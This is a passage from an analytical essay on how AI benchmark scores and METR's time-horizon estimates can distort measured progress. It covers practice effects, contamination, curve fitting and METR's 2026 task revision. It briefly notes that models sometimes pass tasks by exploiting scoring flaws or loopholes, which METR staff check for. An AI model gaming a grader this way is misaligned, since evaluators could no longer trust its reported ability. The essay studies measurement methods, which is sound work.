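The gain from GPT-4o to o3-mini is 11.1 points with the exam's own weights and 7.7 with equal weights. o3-mini's overall lead over DeepSeek-R1 shrinks from 4.9 points with the exam's weights to about 1.5 with equal weights, because DeepSeek-R1 is well behind in mathematics but well ahead in the humanities. The equally weighted figures are rough because some groups contain few questions, and nobody has shown that equal weights are the right ones. Still, an exam of the same difficulty with less mathematics would have shown slower progress over this period.

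### Unequal practice

A newer model may score higher because it has had more practice at that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones on the test. Some developers put question-and-answer examples into their training data. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, tried different mixtures of data and checked how they affected benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, and they doubt that anyone could prevent it.

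They tested 56 base models, which are models that the developer has not yet adapted for conversation. They divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. The two main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Newer models often used more computation in training, so the researchers allowed for that by fitting the equation

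A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. The number r is the score from guessing, α is how fast accuracy rises with log C, and ε is random error. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computation.

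Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the lead almost disappeared on both tests. The researchers later repeated the experiment on five more benchmarks with the same practice material.

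| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Size of the gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After practice, the gap was statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Practice also moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking. In a separate experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, newer models again led on MMLU and GSM8K until all the models had the same practice.

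The researchers also tested whether the extra training simply suited older models better. When they gave the newer models the most favourable training settings they could find, the MMLU gap moved only from −0.5 points to +0.5. They then recreated the original lead using only older models, by giving practice to a copy of each. The practised copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference.

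Practice makes a large difference to measured progress. The researchers drew two curves of the best accuracy at each level of computation, one for models from before November 2023 and one for all models. After every model had practised, the area between the curves shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

This is strong evidence that preparation inflated the gains on these two tests, although it doesn't show that the remaining gap is exactly zero. In a related analysis, the standard error on the remaining gap is 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, so a real lead of about six points on GSM8K would be hard to rule out. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it excludes progress from larger training runs and savings in the cost of running models. For example, Llama 3 8B nearly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to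 train but is about nine times as large and costs much more to run.

MMLU and GSM8K date from 2020 and 2021, before nearly all of the 56 models. The developers of the older models could have prepared for these tests but mostly didn't. The main result therefore concerns unequal preparation and isn't direct evidence about tests written after a model was built.

MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, after most of the models were built. Giving all the models equal practice cut the newer models' lead on it by a third, from 3.6 points to 2.4. But MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. On a version of MMLU-Pro reduced to four options, practice cut the lead by two-thirds, from 4.9 points to 1.6. So newer models can be better prepared even for a test written after they were built, presumably because new tests tend to reuse familiar formats.

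Equal practice is a good correction, but researchers can apply it only to models they can train further, which usually rules out the leading commercial ones.

### Old models under new conditions

Changing a test's format can create a gap between old and new models even when the questions stay the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag and ARC, a test of school-level questions. Testers usually score both by calculating which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones with the same computation. When the researchers instead listed four options and had the model pick one, the newer models led by 11.4 points on HellaSwag and 12.0 on ARC. Switching MMLU the other way, from listed options to likely continuations, reduced the newer models'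 lead from about seven points to less than one.

A multiple-choice prompt can hide knowledge that older models had, even when every model gets the same one, because it rewards a skill that the older models had practised less. Other details of presentation matter too. According to the instructions for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, models often get a question right once somebody improves the typesetting of its formulas or turns an image into text.

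Modern software can also raise an old model's score. A program that lets the model run code and correct its mistakes might get better results from it than any user could when it was new. If the aim is to measure what people could do with the model at the time, the higher score makes later progress look slower than it was.

Testers can't run every old model, because companies withdraw some of them. Google replaced one version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking while Phan and colleagues were revising their paper, so they tested its successor, with a setting that made the answers more random. One such substitution matters little, but over several years the old models that remain available may be mainly those that anyone can download. If these were weaker than the best commercial models of their day, the results will understate how good the best old models were and overstate how fast AI has improved.

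### Scores too low to compare

About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. Blind guessing on those questions alone would earn up to 4.8% of the marks. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less, between 2.7% and 4.6%. They could score this low because the filter had removed many of the questions that such models get right.

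Phan and colleagues warn that small changes close to zero are weak evidence of progress. The *Nature* version reports scores of 2.7 ± 0.6% for GPT-4o and 4.6 ± 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These margins of error are narrow enough that the difference is probably not due only to which questions were included in the exam. It could still come from how the filter affected each model's score rather than from a difference in knowledge.

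Earlier systems also scored just above the guessing rate of 25% on HellaSwag. FastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words, scored 31.6%, less than two points below ESIM+ELMo, so a test that was hard enough for BERT showed little difference between the systems before it.

The effect of a floor on measured progress depends on the unit. In percentage points, a floor squeezes the old models together, so progress seems slow until models rise above it and then seems to take off. Ratios can exaggerate the later gains instead. GPT-5 scores 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, about nine times GPT-4o's score. (OpenAI also had access to the public questions before it released GPT-5, so contamination is possible.)

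Kwa and colleagues included 66 short tasks so that older models would not score near zero. When they calculated growth from 2023 to 2025 without those tasks, the rate was within 11% of the 2019 to 2025 rate. Their long-run growth rate therefore does not seem to result from adding easy tasks for old models.

### Why later weights may speed up AI progress

In Gerschenkron's case, late weights slowed measured growth because the machines whose output expanded fastest also became cheaper. For AI tests, late weights probably tend to speed up measured progress, because authors usually replace saturated tests with ones where scores are still rising. This is an inference from Bortkiewicz's result and from how authors choose questions, and nobody seems to have measured the effect across many benchmarks.

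When gains are in percentage points and the weights add up to one, the result takes a simple form:

late-weighted gain − early-weighted gain = Σ(w₁ − w₀) × g

Here w₀ and w₁ are a subject's early and late weights, and g is the models' gain in that subject. Suppose an early test is 80% factual knowledge and 20% mathematics, and a later one is 40% factual knowledge and 60% mathematics. Over the same period, models gain 10 points in factual knowledge and 50 in mathematics. The early weights give an overall gain of 18 points and the late weights give 34. The 16-point difference comes entirely from giving more weight to mathematics, where models improved faster.

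The argument fails if authors move weight towards tasks on which models make no progress. A filter that keeps only questions current models cannot answer does this at first. Late weights then make progress look slower up to the date of the filter, as they did between ESIM+ELMo and BERT. They make progress look faster over the whole period only if later models improve quickly on the chosen questions. This happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3% within about eight months. It need not happen on every test, since an author might deliberately look for a lasting weakness, or add weight to a subject where scores have risen quickly but are about to reach the ceiling.

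### A wrong answer or a different question

The best argument for using tests written after a model was built is that some abilities matter a great deal now and older models lacked them. One of the tasks used by Kwa and colleagues is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes an expert about eight hours. Test writers would have had little reason to give GPT-2 such a task in 2019, but if it gets zero on the task today, that score is correct. An index that excluded all such tasks because they came late would not measure much of what has changed since 2019.

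A later test can also correct an earlier one, as HellaSwag did by showing that SWAG had overstated BERT's common sense. BERT's 86.7% on SWAG looked close to human performance, so Zellers and colleagues investigated the score. When they removed the description of the scene and left only the four possible endings, BERT still scored 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT had largely learned to recognise the style of machine-written text. When they trained it on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, it scored 34.6%.

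Whether a late test is biased therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the example with models A and B, 0% and 37.5% are correct as the share of A's failures that each model can solve, but badly wrong as estimates of how the models compare on the original 1,000 questions. Similarly, when newer models lead because of practice, the lead is real for a customer, who gets the full benefit of that preparation by using the model as sold. It is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether developers have learned to get more knowledge out of the same computation.

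The rise from 8.0% to 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam is good evidence that GPT-5 can answer many questions that o1 and other models of its time got wrong. It does not show how much better GPT-5 is at academic questions in general, because the exam leaves out questions that an older model answered correctly. Most of the 70,000 attempts ended that way.

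## What happened when the same models were scored on a revised test?

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks it uses to measure time horizons and retested some of the same models. GPT-4's score fell by about a third and GPT-5's rose by about half. The measured rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter. This comes close to an experiment on how revising a test affects a measured growth rate, although METR didn't intend it as one and replaced its testing software at the same time.

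### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. According to METR, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, it counts as a one-hour task.

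Failed attempts don't count. Of the 558 human attempts Kwa and colleagues had at tasks from HCAST, the largest of the three collections they used, only 286 succeeded. When METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%.

The model then attempts each task, typically six or eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Another program marks each attempt pass or fail, and METR's staff look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

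Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. When t equals h, the expression in square brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

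Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks roughly a fifth as long as those on which they succeed half the time. That implies a slope, β, of about 0.86. A model with this slope and a one-hour horizon would succeed on 97% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 80% at 12-minute tasks and 20% at five-hour tasks.

GPT-5's original horizon, the task length at which its success rate was 50%, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. But its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

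METR plots the logarithm of frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by the logarithm of two. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential. If every horizon were too long by the same factor, the line would be higher but have the same slope, so the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors change the measured doubling time only if they affect old and new models differently.

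### What METR changed

METR calls the original test Time Horizon 1 (TH1) and the revised one Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The revision added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also updated the description or the human time of 53 existing tasks, so only 102 of the 228 were unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31.

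All the added tasks came from HCAST. They weren't in the original study and had since passed METR's quality checks. METR selected them later but may have written them earlier. It didn't select them because models failed them, so the revision was a milder change than a filter like the one behind Humanity's Last Exam. The tasks METR removed or altered generally had confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes or loopholes that a model could exploit.

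METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that already had estimates. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold to be retested.

The effect on the doubling time depends on where the trend starts.

| Start of trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
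|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10.2-fold | 17.4-fold |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. In fact, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means the rate is 26% faster. (A driver who cuts a journey time by 21% has to go 26% faster.)

The trend from 2019 stayed the same because METR's revised series still uses TH1 scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and uses TH1.1 only for later models. GPT-4's score fell, but the model came out about halfway between 2019 and the end of 2025, and moving a point near the middle of a fitted line has little effect on its slope. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, so the lower score makes that line noticeably steeper.

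Lowering GPT-4's score also moves growth from the years before its release to the years after, so the revised series bends upwards more. METR found that a straight line fits it slightly less well. On TH1, the doubling rate since 2023 was 19% faster than the rate since 2019, while on the revised series it was 50% faster. The revised series therefore shows much more acceleration, even though the long-run growth rate is the same in both.

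Rescoring the earliest models might not remove the bend. TH1.1 still has 66 of the very short tasks meant for models from before 2023, so the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 might change little. But without a rescoring, nobody knows how much of the slower growth before GPT-4 comes from joining two versions of the test.

### How much came from lower old scores

On TH1.1, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 3.5 minutes, down from 5.4 on TH1. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, up from 289. The horizon therefore grew 54-fold between the two models on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1.

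The second figure is 1.71 times the first. GPT-4's lower score accounts for a factor of 1.54 (5.4 ÷ 3.5), and Opus 4.5's higher score accounts for a factor of 1.11 (320 ÷ 289). Because the factors multiply, it is natural to split the added growth in proportion to their logarithms, which attributes 81% of it to GPT-4's lower score and 19% to Opus 4.5's higher one.

Other endpoints give different shares.

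| Later model | Horizon, TH1 to TH1.1 | Growth since GPT-4, TH1 | Growth since GPT-4, TH1.1 | Share of added growth from GPT-4's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 to 60 min | 10-fold | 17-fold | 86% |
| o3 | 94 to 121 min | 17-fold | 35-fold | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 to 101 min | 16-fold | 29-fold | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 138 to 214 min | 26-fold | 61-fold | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 to 320 min | 54-fold | 91-fold | 81% |

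Fitting a line to all the models avoids having to choose an endpoint. METR's table of old and new scores has both scores for seven models, the five above and the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these scores gives a doubling time of 174 days on TH1 and 138 days on TH1.1. The rate is again 26% faster, so the change in METR's trend since 2023 doesn't seem to come from its TH1.1 fit having fewer models.

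Changing only the two GPT-4 scores reduces the doubling time from 174 days to 146, while changing only the five later scores reduces it to 163. So about three-quarters of the increase in the rate comes from METR's lower estimates for models that were already two or three years old.

All of these horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the March version of GPT-4 overlap heavily, at 2.5 to 10.3 minutes on TH1 and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes on TH1.1. The new doubling time since 2023 also lies within the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR points out that these intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so chance alone should produce smaller differences than the intervals suggest.

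METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of choosing tasks without rigid criteria. It regards TH1.1 as the better set. If so, the old estimate of the growth rate was too low and the new one corrects it. But better tasks are not necessarily more representative, and neither rate can be checked without a definition of the work the tasks are meant to represent.

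### A large change in minutes can be a small change in success

With a slope of 0.86, GPT-4's 35% fall means that its predicted success rate on 5.4-minute tasks dropped only from 50% to 41%. A fairly small number of tasks could cause a drop of that size.

Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons in this range are unusually sensitive. They refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

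Where difficulty barely rises with task length, models do about as well on 20-minute tasks as on 4-minute ones. A few extra passes or failures can then greatly shift the task length at which success crosses 50%. GPT-4's old and new scores all fall in this range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

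This weakens any claim that GPT-4 was much less able than METR first estimated. The growth rate is still affected, because METR calculates it from minutes, and the change in minutes is large.

### Mixing the two versions

Comparing scores from the old and revised tests can make progress appear to accelerate. In the figures given earlier, GPT-5's horizon was 2.7 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was more than five times GPT-5's, but the horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from TH1 and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from TH1.1.

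When all three models are scored on TH1.1, their horizons are 60 minutes, 214 minutes and about 12 hours. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in the first step and 3.4-fold in the second, so the acceleration disappears. This weakens the contrast with the same models' ECI scores, where progress slowed in the second step.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' horizons by varying amounts. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but the 214-minute figure doesn't. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction METR reports, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the steps would be 2.9-fold and 4.2-fold. That would still be a much smaller acceleration than the mixed scores suggest.

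### How much was the software?

Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR moved from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. This change can't explain why the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored lower on TH1.1, because METR had tested that model on the new tasks using Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew it.

To measure the effect of the software on other models, METR ran five of them on the original tasks in both programs.

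| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

METR considers the software a fairly small part of the overall change. In support of this, only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference in scores between Vivaria and Inspect. But GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools happened to suit them. On the same tasks, growth from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 is 31-fold in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect.

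On the revised tasks, the two programs gave almost the same results. GPT-4o scored 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 and 57, and o3 scored 116 and 119. The software probably matters less than the gap between the 31-fold and 45-fold figures suggests, and some of that gap may be luck. But the software may have contributed to the 57% fall in the score of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR rescored using Inspect.

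Moving to Inspect lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 7%, from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%, to 320. When only the effect of the new tasks is counted, GPT-4's lower score accounts for 72% of the added growth between the two models, instead of 81%.

### The shape of the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra term that favoured small values of β and so made every model's curve slightly too shallow. METR's note on modelling choices, from the same month, explains that this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth rate, but the effect was limited, because reducing the newest model's horizon by 20% removes only a third of a doubling, out of more than six between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The TH1 and TH1.1 doubling times that METR published in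 January both predate the correction.

The choice of a logistic curve causes another problem, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and one with a long horizon predicts that they almost never will. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by the natural logarithm of one over its predicted probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 carries a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure with an even chance. A few errors on short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

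In one test, METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on the easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. Doing better on very hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) notes. Both problems arise because the curve has a single slope for easy and hard tasks.

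The March note compares the standard curve with eleven alternatives. Some allow for careless errors, some use a single slope for every model, and some follow the data without assuming any formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest resulting horizon is about one and a half times the shortest. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and METR found that the choice of curve generally affected older models less.

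METR tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and checking their predictions for the missing family. The version with the same slope for every model did best. Nguyen and Fithian used more accuracy measures and found that this single-slope version beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12. Their own more flexible statistical models did better still. So the standard curve is probably not the best available, and its errors are largest for the newest models, which can handle tasks nearly as long as the longest in the set, leaving few results on longer tasks to fit the curve to.

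### A few tasks can move a horizon

Thirty-four of METR's 228 tasks are public. Leaving these out usually changes a model's horizon by no more than 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this comes from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

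*How to game the METR plot* makes the same point about TH1, which had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. One or two extra successes in that range could raise a model's horizon considerably. TH1.1 has more long tasks, so its estimates are tighter. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

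### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' guesses come within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high. This would exaggerate the horizons of the newest models.

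METR used a method called SIMEX to estimate how much errors in the task lengths affected the horizons. It added more random errors, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and made little difference to models older than Claude Opus 4.5. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

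Even a large correction to one model's time horizon changes the growth rate much less than it changes the horizon. The increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected 12 hours is 7.7 doublings. With the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, it is 7.0 doublings, so the average doubling time between the two models would be only 9% longer. If METR also left out the public tasks, the corrected horizon would be 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the uncorrected figure. With the same GPT-4 score, the doubling time would then be 18% longer.

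A separate reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found the same pattern after recalculating the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by about as much as individuals typically differ.

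Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's average excludes failed attempts, even though someone giving up after three hours is evidence that the task would take a person like them longer than that. If two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up after three, METR would call it a one-hour task, which understates how long the task takes the group as a whole.

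The choice of people to time can matter even more than the reanalysis assumes. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's horizons in "human time" refer to someone skilled but new to the project, such as a freelancer. Using maintainers' times for every task would lower all the horizons, but it would not change the doubling time if maintainers were faster by the same ratio on short and long tasks.

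The error in the human times might differ between easy and hard tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't test this. Those tasks would then have taken less time than the people who did the easy ones would have needed, and true growth in horizons would be faster than METR's estimate. The opposite error is also possible. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for which experts had estimated the human times, and found a shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. They suggest that the experts may have underestimated the times for the easier problems in particular, which would lower the horizons of older models most and make progress look too fast.

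The reanalysis is good evidence that ordinary errors in human times don't create the exponential trend. But its 10% limit applies to different analyses of the same tasks. The January revision changed the tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. In its March note, METR likewise considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about how to analyse the results.

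### The November 2026 update

By then METR's longest task was about 30 hours, too short to measure the newest models well. The November update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also covered work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

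In METR's account of the update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would be shorter than TH1.1's 131 days since 2023 but longer than its 89 days since 2024, so it could suggest that progress had either sped up or slowed down. Either comparison would be sound only if the two trends covered the same period and treated the older models in the same way.

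The January revision gives an idea of how much older models' scores could affect the measured rate of progress. Suppose a new model had a horizon of 32 hours, which is five doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. If a new set of tasks lowered Sonnet's horizon by 35%, as happened to GPT-4, the increase would be 5.6 doublings. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 3.6.

If METR instead kept the old scores and used the new tasks only for newer models, any difference in difficulty between the two sets would look like growth, or hide real growth, at the switch. Scoring several models on both sets would separate a difference in difficulty from real growth, as long as the models aren't all near the top of the old set or the bottom of the new one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would be useful here because their TH1.1 horizons range from one to 12 hours.

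## What does a fixed set of tasks show, and who chooses it?

METR's measured growth rate would not have shifted in January 2026 if METR had kept the same tasks. But a fixed set of tasks can also give the wrong rate. Progress looks too slow when models reach the maximum score, and too fast when developers find out what the tasks are.

Suppose the best model scores 50% and each year's successor improves by 1 in log-odds. The yearly scores are then 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 3, even though the improvement in log-odds is the same every year.

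Contamination works in the other direction. If a model would answer a share s of the questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a random share c of them, it scores

s + c(1 − s)

because memorised answers only help on questions it would otherwise have missed. Say an older model scores an honest 50% and a newer one would score an honest 60% but has memorised a tenth of the answers. The newer model gets 64%, so the gain looks like 14 points instead of 10. For a model with an honest score of 95%, the same leak adds only half a point. Contamination changes the measured rate only if some models have seen more of the test than others. Unequal practice at the type of question can do the same without any leak.

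### A fresh copy of GSM8K

One way to detect memorised answers is to write a new test that matches the old one and give models both. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their annotators looked at three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after a second person's attempt to solve them and a quality audit. The team then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left the 1,205 problems that make up GSM1k.

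The new test closely matched GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

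The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, though this explained only about a third of the variation. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite.

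The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing, which is reassuring for anyone tracking progress at the frontier. The losses were small partly because these models already reported over 95% on GSM8K, and a model that would score 95% without memorising the test can gain at most 5 points by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that strong models reason well enough for leaked answers to stop mattering. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and they doubt that the company took special care over the data for that one model.

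A fresh copy of a test also can't detect unequal practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice accounted for most of the newer models' lead on GSM8K. Much of that lead would presumably carry over to GSM1k, since practice at school arithmetic helps with new problems as well as old ones.

Zhang and colleagues took their idea from a 2019 study of image recognition by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. But gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one, so the inflated scores had not exaggerated progress.

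Mathematics competitions provide new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested models on contests soon after they took place and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, the American competition that OTIS Mock AIME imitates. The best models still did well on newer and harder contests.

The evidence is thinner for long tasks. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin checked 35 families of METR's HCAST tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin concludes that memorisation raised scores by an unknown and uneven amount. Leaving out METR's 34 public tasks made little difference to most horizons, but those 34 may not include every task whose solution is online. Testing models on newly written tasks like HCAST's would give stronger evidence, but writing and timing long software projects costs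 far more than writing school arithmetic problems.

### Time horizons in other fields

A test free of contamination can still cover too narrow a range of tasks. In July 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether software tasks were unusual. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. On benchmarks where a model operates a web browser or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

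Most of these benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR used the average slope from its own tasks, where each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by about 0.6. The estimated growth rate depends on this assumption. If success on tasks of a given length rises from 30% to 70%, the log-odds rise by 1.7, which means 2.8 doublings of the horizon at a slope of 0.6. If the true slope were 1.2, there would be only 1.4 doublings. METR could check the assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and found that it exaggerated growth there because the real slope was much steeper.

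The human times were also rough. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on job interview preparation. For the driving software, METR converted the distance between human interventions into time using assumed speeds. METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy, and it trusts the overall pattern more.

In some fields the measure fails altogether. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly shows that a video's length is a poor guide to the difficulty of a question about it. The price of a job can also be a poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than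 on cheap ones. A fee may still be a good measure of how much a job matters, but it can't replace human time as a measure of difficulty.

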